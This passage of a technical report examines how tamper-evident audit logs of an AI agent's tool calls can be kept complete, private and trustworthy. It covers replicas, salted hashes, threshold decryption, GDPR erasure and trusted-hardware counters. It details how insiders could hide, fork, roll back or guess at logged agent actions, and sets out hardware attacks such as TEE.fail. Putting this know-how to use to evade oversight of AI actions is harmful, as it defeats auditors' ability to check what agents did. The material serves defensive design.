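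N5 could prove that its answer is complete if the replicas built a second Merkle tree, with the entries sorted by supplier number, and included its root in the checkpoint. Suppose the twenty payments to supplier 23 occupy positions 301 to 320 in this tree. N5 would have to return all of them, along with the entries at positions 300 and 321, which belong to suppliers 22 and 24. If it left out ten payments, there would be gaps in the positions. Each replica would have to rebuild the tree before signing, to check that it is correct. Five signatures would then guarantee that at least three honest replicas had done this.

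An auditor who downloads the whole log does not need an honest search service. If the recomputed root matches a checkpoint with five signatures, nothing is missing up to that checkpoint. At the 512 bytes per entry that Agent Flight Recorder uses, a year of the invoice agent's log comes to about 187 MB, which any tax office could handle. Downloading a public log could be much harder. A Sello receipt takes 467 bytes, so a million agents each making 1,000 calls a day would add 467 GB daily. Even with the full log, the tax office cannot pick out one supplier's payments if the names are encrypted and the company withholds the keys.

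The third remedy is to query several nodes. If the tax office queries three replicas, at least one is honest, and the combined results are complete as long as that replica is up to date and its index works. The tax office should combine the results instead of taking a vote, because two dishonest replicas could outvote the honest one and exclude entry 412. They cannot add a false entry to the combined results, because it would have no inclusion proof. Figuera suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that it stays hidden only if all of them withhold it.

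### How complete are real search services?

Website owners face a similar search problem in Certificate Transparency, since they need to find any certificate that someone else obtained in their name. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) suggests that monitoring services arose because reading whole logs is difficult, and that owners then have to trust those services.

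Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five of these services on 6,000 websites in October 2018 and January 2019. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the services together returned 382,051 different certificates. Censys missed 12.6% of them, crt.sh 14.4%, Facebook's service 34.0%, SSLMate 47.1% and Google's 52.3%. The services missed a smaller share for less popular sites. Censys missed at most 1% in any group of these sites, while Google's service missed at least 6.7%.

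Nobody knows how many certificates existed, so Li and colleagues compared each service with the combined results of all five. The fifth service they added still contributed 5,743 certificates that the other four had missed, so the true number was probably higher than the combined total, and each service may have missed more than the percentages indicate. To avoid these services, an owner would have had to download about 28 GB a day, even for the smallest sufficient set of logs.

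Li and colleagues identified ordinary causes. crt.sh had left some certificates unprocessed for over a year, Censys had apparently lost data while moving its systems, and some services limited the number of results. SSLMate refused searches for four large hosting domains, which helps explain its high figure. Its founder says in *Reliability of Monitors* (Ayer, 2023) that the researchers misused his service, so the 47.1% deserves particular caution.

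*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported a longer test, covering six services and 3,996 websites over 52 days in early 2020. Every service missed some of the 964,050 certificates at some point, from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the service. Some of the misses were delays, since crt.sh and SSLMate returned every certificate at least once. But Entrust's service, which showed at most 5,000 results per search, never returned 517,837 of them.

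Some of these faults would help an attacker. Entrust's search was case-sensitive and found none of the 1,428 certificates with mixed-case names. An attacker could therefore have hidden a certificate from Entrust's users by changing the capitalisation of the website's name. In the invoice log, a dishonest company might write the supplier's name in an unusual way so that an honest node's search missed call 412.

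Sun and colleagues propose "watchers" that regularly compare the services' results. Their prototype downloaded only about 1.2 MB per website, so owners could run a watcher for their own sites. The prototype discards certificates that only one or two services return, with exceptions for very recent and short-lived ones. In the trial, this rule mostly removed email certificates and certificates with misread dates. However, it could also discard a genuine certificate if four of the six services hid it. An audit log can avoid this risk by requiring inclusion proofs.

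Both studies measured faults in services that were presumably trying to return everything. Their failure rates show how easily a dishonest node could excuse a missing entry, but not how often it would withhold one. N5, for example, could blame the absence of entry 412 on a backlog. Li and colleagues suggest planting test certificates and searching for them, which would catch a broken index but not a node that hides one particular payment.

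*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a website owner whose hired monitor raised no alarm about a rogue certificate. It describes a version of the protocol with receipts that a test can use to establish whether the monitor was at fault. Monitors can also use the receipts to check one another.

### What Audita's proofs leave open

Audita is Du and Chen's system for assigning responsibility after accidents. Its recorder collects messages for a fixed period, then seals the batch by signing and publishing its Merkle root. Du and Chen prove that, after sealing, forged messages cannot affect the verdict, and deleted messages can make the verdict less certain but cannot raise the minimum responsibility assigned to anyone whose own messages all verify. In 450 simulated deletions, Audita flagged every missing message and identified its author, and the range of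 responsibility it reported always contained the true value.

The tampering proof assumes that the recorder sealed every message before the attack. Before sealing the batch that contains entry 412, a dishonest recorder can drop the payment, the bank's confirmation and anything else that cites either message. The sealed batch then shows no sign of the payment. Du and Chen treat this as a compromise of the live recorder and rely on short batches and several copies of the recorder to limit it.

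The same proof does not cover insiders who sign with valid keys. Du and Chen cover them in separate theorems about protecting other people from false blame. Suppose a corrupt payment agent sends the 48,000 euros only if a clerk's routine approval arrives, and cites that approval. The payment would not have happened without the clerk, so the clerk is a real cause of it.

Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents using this attack and a related one. The innocent party's causal involvement reached the maximum every time, but Audita never found that party culpable. A finding of culpability requires evidence from the accused's own conduct that the accused broke a registered duty. This rule protects the clerk, but it does not reveal the true amount if the company signs an entry for 4,800 euros instead of 48,000.

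Outsiders can check these results only if most of the keepers, the parties that cosign each batch, are honest. With seven keepers, this condition still holds if three are dishonest, but those three could help to fork the record if five signatures were enough to seal a batch.

### Who can detect each change

The table assumes that at most two of the seven replicas are dishonest.

| Role | Possible change to call 412 | Detectable? | By whom |
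|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replica | Refuses to hand over the entry, or serves a log that ends at 411 | Yes | An auditor with replies from five replicas |
| Leader | Delays the entry or leaves it out | Yes, after the timeout | An honest replica that received the entry from the recorder |
| Leader | Places the payment before the withdrawal of its approval | Sometimes | Replicas that noted the order of arrival, or the authorization server |
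| Node that assigns times | Backdates the entry | Only if the false time falls outside the surrounding checkpoints | Anyone with the witnesses' timestamps |
| Administrator of one node | Makes the node sign a second version | Yes, if both signed versions survive | Anyone who compares them |
| Administrator of the key list | Adds a false key for the bank, or revokes the real one early | Yes | The bank, or an auditor with an older copy of the list |
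| Node that answers searches | Leaves the entry out of the results | Yes | An auditor who reads the whole log or also asks an honest, up-to-date node |
| Recorder, before sealing | Drops the payment and every message that cites it | Not from the log | The bank, from its own records |
| Holder of the recorder's key | Records 4,800 euros instead of 48,000 | Not from the log | The bank or the supplier |

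## What can one logging node learn about the agent and its users?

Two dishonest replicas out of seven cannot change entry 412, because a false version needs five signatures. But if all seven nodes hold the entry in readable form, the administrator of N5 can copy it without an accomplice. The other six nodes cannot undo the leak and probably won't detect it. Copying a file requires no signature, so it doesn't leave the contradictory signatures that an investigator could compare after a fork in the log.

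Each extra replica also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation running a replica has an independent 1% chance per year that somebody there leaks the log. With seven replicas, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, in a year and 34% over six years. Ten replicas would tolerate three dishonest organisations instead of two, but would raise the yearly chance of a leak to 9.6%.

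### What agents leave in their logs

Entry 412 contains the names of a supplier and a clerk, a bank account and an amount. Other entries may reveal much more, because agents also use tools to retrieve information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation broadly enough to include any model request that makes an outside system retrieve information. If the invoice agent checks a bill against the supplier's emails, a recorder that stores tool results will store those emails too. Agent Flight Recorder keeps return values, the changes a call made, the approver's identity and the text the approver saw. If the log includes prompts, it may also contain a clerk's remark that a supplier is ill and needs the money early.

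If the harness logs a request with its authorization token, anyone who sees the entry may be able to use the token until it expires. A leak at N5 could then lead to payments the company never ordered. The recorder can log a hash of the token instead, provided the token is too random to guess. Figuera requires at least 128 bits of unpredictable content.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Many designs store the contents of entries elsewhere and give the logging nodes only hashes. An insider can still hash every plausible payment and look for a match, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256.

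Suppose N5 holds the hash of a payee and an amount, and its administrator has a list of 5,000 possible payees. If amounts are in whole euros up to a million, there are five billion combinations. An Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for gaming, computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second:

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{27 \times 10^9 \text{ per second}} \approx 0.19 \text{ seconds}$$

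A full entry takes longer because SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks. A 476-byte entry needs eight blocks, which raises the time to about 1.5 seconds. Data-centre processors would not help the administrator. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* describes trials in which the gaming card beat two far more expensive ones.

The standard remedy is a salt, a random number that the recorder adds to the entry before hashing:

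$$c = H(\text{salt} \parallel \text{entry})$$

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To rule out a single candidate payment, the insider would have to try all of them, which would take one card 4 × 10²⁰ years and a billion cards 400 billion years.

This works only if the salt stays secret. Websites usually store a password's salt next to its hash, because that salt only has to stop attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all users. If N5 had the salt for entry 412, guessing the payment would again take 0.19 seconds. The company therefore has to keep the salt with the entry's contents and give both to the auditor.

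One secret key for all entries would also stop N5 from guessing. However, the tax office needs that key to check entry 412, and could then guess the contents of every other entry. A separate salt for each entry avoids this. IETF's *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (2026), a draft standard, salts each field, so that the company can reveal the amount and withhold the payee. Without salts, hashing fields separately would make guessing easier, since the insider could find the payee and the amount separately with about a million hashes instead of five billion. The draft also adds decoy hashes that belong to no field, which hide how many fields the company has withheld.

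Agent Flight Recorder encrypts an entry's contents but leaves a hash of the unencrypted contents readable in the record. The paper by Bindschaedler and colleagues does not mention a salt. An insider could therefore test guesses about the contents against the hash without decrypting the entry.

Unpredictable fields may protect some entries by accident. If the contents include a bank reference of eight random digits, there are a hundred million times as many candidates, and the search takes about seven months at the card's full speed. Someone who rents a few hundred cards could finish it in a day. A payment that the company's rules blocked has no bank reference, so its contents would be easier to guess.

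Inclusion proofs can also leak the contents of other entries if the hashes are unsalted. In the toy tree, the proof for entry 412 gave the auditor the hash of entry 411, which was 87. With the toy function, only payments of 1,200 euros, 10,900 euros and so on in steps of 9,700 produce that value. With unsalted SHA-256, an auditor who tried every plausible payment would find only one match, and so learn about a payment that the company did not mean to disclose.

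### What encryption leaves visible

Even if N5's administrator cannot read or guess the contents of an entry, they can see when it arrives and how long it is. With Agent Flight Recorder, they can also see the tool name, which is unencrypted. From these details, the administrator can count the company's payments, see when it makes them, and notice if they stop for a week. If a staff-management agent uses the same log, a call to `read_personnel_file` followed by `revoke_access` may reveal a dismissal before the employee hears of it.

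Designs meant to disclose little can have the same weakness. Receipts in IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) omit prompts and parameters but record the tool name, the time and whether the system allowed the call. An IETF draft for such receipts also permits the size and hash of a tool's input or output, and the size would help an insider discard guesses of the wrong length.

In Sello, services sign receipts for the agent's calls. Each receipt's contents are encrypted, but its header shows which service signed it. If an agent books medical appointments, the clinic's name may be the sensitive part. The header also contains the hash of the agent's authorization token. Every service that receives the token can compute this hash and find the agent's other receipts, so a supplier whose billing system receives the token could learn which other services a customer's agent uses. Using a separate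 token for each service would prevent this, but the agent's owner would then have more hashes to search for.

The recorder can hide the tool name by encrypting it with the rest of the entry, and hide lengths by padding every entry to the same size. Hiding the timing is harder, because the recorder has to send entries on a fixed schedule and fill the gaps with encrypted dummies. If the agent makes all its 1,000 calls in an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour, a schedule of one entry a minute falls behind by 65 an hour. After eight hours, 520 entries are waiting, and the last one leaves the company's machines almost nine hours after the action. Until then, the company can alter it. Sending one entry every 28.8 seconds avoids the queue but produces 3,000 entries a day, two thirds of them dummies. At 512 bytes each, they take up only 1.5 MB, which is probably acceptable to a company that needs this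 protection.

### The company as keyholder

Encryption lets a node store an entry without being able to read it. Sello's services encrypt each receipt to the agent's owner, using the public key in the signed authorization token so that a hijacked agent cannot substitute a different recipient. This relies on the token's issuer to enter the right key and on the owner not to lose the private key, without which all past receipts are unreadable.

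If the owner is the invoice company, the tax office can read a receipt only with the company's help. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well, but has not built this. The regulator could then read them without asking the company, but anyone who stole the regulator's key could read the receipts of every company it supervised.

Agent Flight Recorder lets the company disclose one entry at a time. The company holds a master secret and derives from it a key for each batch of 100 entries, and from each batch key a separate key for every entry:

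$$K_5 = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, 5) \qquad k_{5,412} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_5, 412)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and like a hash, it cannot be reversed. If the company gives the tax office only the key for entry 412, the office can decrypt that entry and check it against the hash in the log, but it cannot derive K₅ or read the other 99 entries in the batch. If the company supplies a false key, the office will detect it because the result will not match the hash.

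The scheme protects the company's secrets as long as nobody else gets the batch key or the master secret. A court that obtains K₅ can read all 100 entries, and a thief with the master secret can read every year of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise selective disclosure only for cooperative audits. An uncooperative company can claim to have lost the keys.

### Three nodes out of seven

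Threshold decryption lets the nodes open an entry together without the company, but no node can open one alone. Each node holds a share of a private key, and a fixed number of nodes must cooperate to use it.

Adi Shamir published the underlying method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any three of the seven nodes should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and gives node number x the share

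$$s(x) = 42 + 3x + 2x^2 \pmod{97}$$

N1 gets 47, N2 gets 56, N3 gets 69, and so on up to N7, which gets 64. N1, N2 and N3 can compute the key as 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. N1 and N2 alone can work out only that the key equals N3's share minus 27. N3's share could be any of 97 values, so all 97 possible keys remain equally likely.

If the nodes actually assembled the key, whoever did so could read the whole log. They avoid this by applying their shares to one entry at a time. The encrypted form of entry 412 includes a number c, and decryption requires c raised to the power of the key. Each node raises c to the power of its own share and sends only the result to the tax office, which combines them:

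$$(c^{47})^{3} \cdot (c^{56})^{-3} \cdot c^{69} = c^{42}$$

This opens only entry 412. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the share from c⁴⁷.

If f nodes may be dishonest, the threshold t must be high enough that they cannot read entries by themselves and low enough that they cannot block an audit by refusing to help:

$$f + 1 \le t \le n - f$$

With seven nodes, two of them dishonest, the threshold t can be three, four or five. If t is three, two insiders learn nothing from their shares, but any three can read the entire log. An audit then fails only if five or more nodes refuse to help. If t is five, reading the log takes five insiders, but a company can keep call 412 hidden if just three nodes refuse to help. The lower threshold seems better if people fear a cover-up more than a leak.

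Three nodes that work together to read entries in secret leave no evidence, so a consortium could exceed its assumed number of dishonest nodes for years without knowing it. If three former members kept their shares, they can also decrypt every old entry they have a copy of, even if all the current members are honest.

Threshold decryption also limits what replicas can check before they sign. They can verify the recorder's signature and the entry's position, but not whether the encrypted text contains a payment. A dishonest company could submit random bytes as entry 412, and the tax office would find out only when it tried to read them. The company's signature would at least show who had submitted them. The company could also sabotage later audits by handing out faulty key shares, so the nodes should generate the key jointly, with a protocol that lets them check one another's shares.

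### Giving the contents to fewer nodes

Hyperledger Fabric, the ledger system with known members, has a simpler way to limit who can read an entry. In a private data collection, only the organisations on a list receive the contents. Their nodes store the contents in a separate database, and all nodes store a hash of them. The ordering service, which sets the sequence of entries, receives only the hash.

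Suppose the collection for payments includes the company, N1 and N2. An employee at N5 can no longer copy the supplier's name, but one at N1 or N2 still can. Fabric's documentation warns that outsiders may guess predictable values, such as amounts, by brute force, and recommends adding a salt to the data before it is hashed. The other five nodes can confirm that a disclosed payment matches the hash if they have the salt. Members outside the collection can also see when somebody writes to it.

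Restricting the contents to fewer nodes makes them easier to lose or withhold:

| Arrangement | Who, besides the company, can read entry 412 | Who can keep an auditor from reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies on seven nodes | Any one node | All seven nodes and the company together |
| Private data collection with N1 and N2 | N1 or N2 | N1, N2 and the company together |
| Encrypted, with keys held by the company | Nobody, unless the keys leak | The company |
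| Encrypted, threshold of three | Any three nodes | Any five nodes, if the company refuses too |
| Encrypted, threshold of five | Any five nodes | Any three nodes, if the company refuses too |

Some confidential ledgers instead process readable entries inside trusted hardware, which moves the trust to the hardware's maker.

### Searching without revealing the question

A node's administrator can also learn from the queries the node receives. If the tax office asks N5 for every payment to supplier 23, N5's administrator knows which supplier the office is investigating and may warn that supplier.

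Private information retrieval lets the office fetch an entry without revealing which one. In a simple version with two nodes, the office picks a random set of entries, say 411 and 413, and asks N1 for their total, which is 4,700 euros. It asks N2 for the total of the same set plus entry 412, which is 52,700 euros. The difference, 48,000 euros, is the amount in entry 412. Each node receives only a random set, but comparing the two requests reveals that they differ by entry 412. Practical versions combine the bits of whole entries, which may be encrypted, instead of adding amounts. A dishonest node can still return a wrong total, so the office should check the retrieved entry with an inclusion proof.

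Each node has to process about half the log for every lookup. Figuera cites a 2019 study by Kales and colleagues on private retrieval for Certificate Transparency, and expects the technique to add significant overhead to Sello. For the tax office, downloading the invoice agent's whole log takes fewer resources and doesn't require trusting two nodes not to collude.

### Erasing an entry that others have signed

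The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Suppose the supplier in call 412 is a sole trader who later asks the company to erase the payment details. The company may have to wait until other laws no longer require it to keep them. Deleting the whole entry from every node would leave a gap in the log, so designers usually propose deleting only the contents or the key and keeping the hash.

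The company can recompute the key for entry 412 after deleting it, as long as it has K₅, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require it to destroy or re-wrap the batch's key material too. But K₅ comes from the master secret, so the company would have to destroy that as well, after saving the keys for all the entries it still needs. Generating an independent random key for each entry would be simpler, and a year's worth of 32-byte keys would take less than 12 MB. Either way, the tax office must also delete any key it received in an audit, and no one can verify that it kept no copy.

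The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. The board strongly discourages storing readable personal data on a blockchain and prefers ledgers whose members need permission to join, because responsibilities are then clearer. An audit log run by seven named organisations fits that preference. The guidelines also count metadata, such as transaction identifiers and event logs, as personal data if it makes someone identifiable. Deleting the contents of entry 412 may therefore not be enough if its metadata still points to the supplier.

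According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the EDPB says that unsalted hashes generally do not provide enough confidentiality on a public blockchain, and that even a salted hash remains personal data. Deleting an encryption key makes the contents unreadable only until somebody breaks the cipher, and the administrator of N5 could keep the encrypted entry for decades until that happens. If a ledger cannot delete personal data, the company has to make the data anonymous on request, and where necessary other nodes must delete their copies. A company that has not planned for this might have to delete the whole chain.

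The EDPB is more favourable to commitments that hide a value perfectly. Once the original data and the random number behind such a commitment are deleted, what remains on the ledger is useless. A salted SHA-256 hash does not quite hide a value perfectly. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of a 128-bit salt and one of the five billion payments, but 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so almost certainly only one combination produces the recorded hash. Someone with unlimited computing power could find that combination, and so identify the payment, even after the company had deleted the salt.

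A Pedersen commitment, which dates from 1991, does hide the value perfectly:

$$C = g^{m} h^{r}$$

Here m is the amount, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public. For every amount, some r gives the same C, so after the company deletes r, no computation can reveal the amount. The same property weakens the audit log, because anyone who could compute how g and h are related, for example with a powerful enough quantum computer, could find a second r that makes the commitment fit 4,800 euros instead of 48,000. No commitment can both hide a value perfectly and make it impossible to reopen with a different value, so the designer has to choose whether secrecy or integrity depends on the limits of computers.

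It is still unclear which methods count as erasure. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognise specific cryptographic approaches as fully compliant. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for not explaining further when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

Whether a log entry is personal data may also differ from node to node. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) describes a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for consultation until 30 October, also accept that the result may vary between entities. On that view, a salted hash of call 412 might be anonymous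 at N5 but personal data at the company, which has the salt. The hash would become personal data at N5 too if N5's administrator obtained the salt or could identify the supplier from the entry's time and tool name.

A dishonest company could also use erasure to destroy evidence. It might claim the supplier asked for deletion, destroy the key to entry 412, and leave the tax office with a hash that nobody can match to a payment. The nodes can make this harder by requiring each erasure to have its own log entry, with the supplier's signed request and the date the legal retention period ended. With threshold decryption, the company cannot erase the entry on its own. Honest nodes would check the request, delete their encrypted copies and refuse any later decryption. If two dishonest nodes kept copies, they would still need a third share to read them.

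## Can trusted hardware replace honest operators?

With threshold decryption, the administrator of N5 cannot read an entry alone, but N5 also cannot check what the entry contains before signing it. Trusted hardware might avoid this trade-off. It is a processor that isolates a program and signs evidence of which program is running. The program on N5 could read and check entry 412 inside the processor, and N5's administrator could not see the entry or change what the program did with it. If the isolation never failed, the administrator's honesty would matter much less.

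### What the processor signs

The main trusted execution environments for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX isolates part of a program, while the other two isolate a whole virtual machine. In all three, the processor keeps the host's operating system and administrator out of the protected memory, and encrypts the protected data it stores in the memory modules.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check over a network that a machine is running a particular program in this way. Suppose the tax office wants to check N5:

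1. When N5 starts the log program, the processor hashes the code it loads. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program generates a signing key inside the protected memory.
3. The tax office sends N5 a random number, so that N5 cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The processor produces a report with the measurement, the version of its own firmware, the program's public key and the random number. It signs the report with an attestation key, which depends on a secret inside the chip.
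5. The tax office checks the signature using certificates from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.

If everything matches, the tax office learns that the signing key belongs to an unmodified copy of that program on a genuine chip, but not whether the program has errors or the entries it receives are true. The report also doesn't show who holds the machine, a gap that *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) tries to close.

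### Five replicas instead of seven

A log needs 3f + 1 replicas because a dishonest node can sign two versions of one entry. Chun and colleagues showed in 2007 that a small trusted component in each node can prevent this. Their component, A2M, keeps a list that the node can add to but not overwrite, and signs a statement of what each position contains. TrInc, which Levin and colleagues published in 2009, reduces the component to little more than a counter and a key. MinBFT, by Veronese and colleagues, is a replication protocol similar to PBFT that uses such a counter.

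Suppose N4 is a dishonest leader. Its component attaches the next counter value to every message it signs and never uses a value twice. N4 proposes 48,000 euros for entry 412, and the component signs this proposal with the value 900. If N4 then proposes 4,800 euros for the same entry, that message gets the value 901. Honest replicas process N4's messages strictly in order, so a replica that receives message 901 first waits for message 900. It then detects the two conflicting proposals and keeps the first.

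In the earlier derivation, two quorums had to share f + 1 nodes so that at least one would be honest. If even a dishonest node cannot sign twice, sharing one node is enough:

$$2q - n \ge 1, \qquad q \le n - f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 2f + 1$$

To tolerate two dishonest nodes, the log therefore needs five replicas and a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least one node, and if two nodes stay silent, the other three can continue. Unlike the earlier protocols with 2f + 1 replicas, this one stays safe however slow the network is. If the replicas hold readable entries and each organisation has the 1% yearly chance of a leak assumed earlier, keeping five copies instead of seven also lowers the overall yearly chance from 6.8% to 4.9%.

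### A program that forgets

All of this requires the component to keep its counter when it restarts. According to *TEE Is Not a Healer*, by Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, trusted hardware protects a program's state only while the program runs. To preserve its state across a restart, the program saves it to disk, encrypted and signed. An administrator cannot read or edit the file, but can keep an old copy and give it to the program at the next start.

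*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes an isolated program that guards a bank account with a balance of 300. The account's owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the program with the first saved state and has 300 to spend again.

The same trick forks the five-node log. Suppose N3 is the leader, and its program signs the 48,000 version of entry 412 with N1 and N2. N3's administrator then restarts the program from the state it saved after entry 411. The restored state has no record of that version, so the program signs the 4,800 version with N4 and N5. If messages between the two pairs are slow, both versions get three signatures, even though nobody has broken the hardware and every program ran as written.

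Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, proves that this problem is general. Agreement again requires 3f + 1 nodes if the isolated programs have no trusted storage that survives a restart and messages may take arbitrarily long.

A counter in permanent memory could show that the saved state is old. Intel offered one with SGX, but Matetic and colleagues found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. At 1,000 entries a day, the invoice log would reach that limit in under three years. Anyone who removed the battery that powers the machine's settings could also delete the counters. Intel has since withdrawn support for them.

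ROTE stores the counter on other machines instead. Before N3's program accepts a new state, it sends the new counter value to isolated programs on the other nodes and waits for enough of them to confirm it. On a local network, this adds one or two milliseconds to each update. After a restart, N3's program requests the latest value from the other nodes and rejects any saved state with a lower one. The latest value is lost only if the whole group is reset at once.

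The number of nodes follows from the same counting as before. If u nodes may be unreachable, N3 can wait for only n − u answers. The group that stored the value and the group that later reports it must share at least f + 1 nodes, because f of them may have broken hardware and lie:

$$2(n-u) - n \ge f + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge f + 2u + 1$$

With f and u both at two, this gives seven nodes. Decentralized Thoughts points out that malicious nodes can also stop responding, so u must be at least f, and ROTE needs at least 3f + 1 nodes after all.

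Nimble (Angel et al., 2023) uses a simple majority. Its isolated programs sign the latest hash of a log and keep it only in working memory, which an administrator cannot roll back while the program runs. A program that restarts loses its memory and its key, so it counts as a new node. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that Nimble, unlike ROTE, has a procedure for admitting replacements.

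Five nodes can therefore tolerate two dishonest operators again, but this now requires all parties to agree on which keys are currently valid and at least three nodes to keep running. If a power cut or a shared software update restarts three nodes at once, the log halts.

Nimble also records updates in batches to save time. *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that this leaves periods when someone could restore old data undetected. An audit log that relied on Nimble would therefore need to wait until Nimble had recorded the batch containing entry 412 before treating the payment as protected. Without batching, Nimble was 208 times slower than Rollbaccine's own method in a test of file operations.

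Some rollbacks are legitimate, for instance after a faulty update damages a database. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a system that permits a rollback if a stated policy authorises it.

### The Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs the whole replica, including the log's rules, inside trusted hardware. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) separates the operators, who run the machines, from the consortium members, who govern the service. The log's integrity and secrecy depend on the processor's manufacturer being trustworthy and the code inside the hardware being correct, but not on the honesty of the operators, the users or any single member. The design also assumes that operators do not deliberately take the service offline, although a company might do so to hide a payment.

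CCF's replication protocol resembles Raft, so it needs only a majority of nodes to agree, and five nodes tolerate two failures. A node that crashes is not allowed to resume from its disk and must rejoin with a new identity. This rule protects the running service from rollback, much as Nimble's method does.

CCF answers a request before other nodes have copied the result. An entry becomes final only when the leader has signed a Merkle root that covers it and a majority of nodes have stored that signature. The recorder therefore has to check the status of entry 412 again before the company relies on it.

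If the seven organisations in the example formed such a consortium, N5's administrator would see only encrypted files. All approved nodes share the key to these files and keep it inside their hardware. The log program controls what each user can read, so it could show the tax office every payment and each supplier only its own.

Members have to vote before the program or its rules can change. Under the default rules, more than half of them must approve:

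- a new version of the code;
- a new node, user or member;
- a change in the number of members needed to recover lost data;
- a change to the voting rules.

The ledger stores the proposals and signed votes unencrypted, so an auditor can see who supported each proposal. Four of the seven organisations could approve a program that shows entry 412 to everyone, or one that omits it from search results, but not secretly. The consortium can also choose weaker rules. Howard and colleagues mention letting a member who is also an operator add and remove nodes alone.

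If most nodes fail, the members can restart the service from a single copy of the ledger, although they may lose the latest entries. The new service has a different identity, so users can detect the restart. To decrypt the old entries, a set number of members must submit their shares of a key. Members could also combine these shares outside the hardware and read the ledger in secret, so choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as in threshold decryption.

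Howard and colleagues name two Microsoft services built on CCF, Azure Confidential Ledger and Azure Managed CCF. Azure Confidential Ledger runs on several nodes in Microsoft's cloud, so its customers rely on the hardware to keep out Microsoft, which wrote the framework and runs the machines.

### Attacks since 2025

In 2025, several research groups showed that a person with access to a server could defeat this protection:

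| Attack | Access it needs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device between a memory module and its slot | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | A device on the memory connection | Intel SGX on servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the connection to newer DDR5 memory | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, Nvidia's protection for graphics processors |
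| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software only | The secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips |

Both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. As Sakurai explains, if a program stores the same value twice at the same address, the encrypted result is the same. TEE.fail's device records the encrypted traffic, and the attackers learn secrets from the values that repeat. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to one physical location.

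The TEE.fail attack requires equipment that costs less than 1,000 dollars. Its discoverers said they could in some cases extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker with such a key can sign a report that an approved program is running while actually running a different one.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had published advisories about TEE.fail, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Both companies regard this kind of physical attack as outside what their products protect against. A real fix would require a new encryption circuit in the processor. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware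 fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

A locked server room does not stop every attack, because some do not require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a two-step example. MilanLaunchy uses a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the chip's security processor, and BadFuse then exploits weak access controls to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

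The five-node log is especially vulnerable to a stolen key. Suppose N3 is the leader and its administrator has extracted the key from the trusted component. N3 can give two proposals the same counter value, then send one to N1 and N2 and the other to N4 and N5. Counting N3's own signature, each version gets three, so one broken chip is enough to fork the log. Without trusted hardware, forking the seven-node log would take three dishonest operators. In CCF, one broken chip would also expose the shared key that decrypts every encrypted entry.

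Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Proteus*, combine the two approaches. Their log first commits an entry on the assumption that the hardware works. It then audits the entry in the background with a protocol for dishonest nodes, which needs no extra messages. They prove that the number of nodes must satisfy

$$N \ge 2(c + f_{\text{live}}) + f_{\text{safe}} + 1$$

Here c is the number of nodes that may crash, f_live is the number of compromised nodes the log must tolerate without halting, and f_safe is the number it must tolerate without forking. If two nodes may crash and no hardware fails, five nodes are enough. If the log must also prevent two compromised nodes from forking it, it needs seven.

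Users can choose whether to wait for the audit. Mishra and colleagues suggest, for example, that large bank transfers might justify the wait. The invoice company could wait for the audit on call 412 and accept the faster confirmation for small payments. In tests, the audits finished 15% sooner than confirmations in Autobahn, a recent protocol that tolerates dishonest nodes, but throughput was 11% lower.

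### When the company owns the machine

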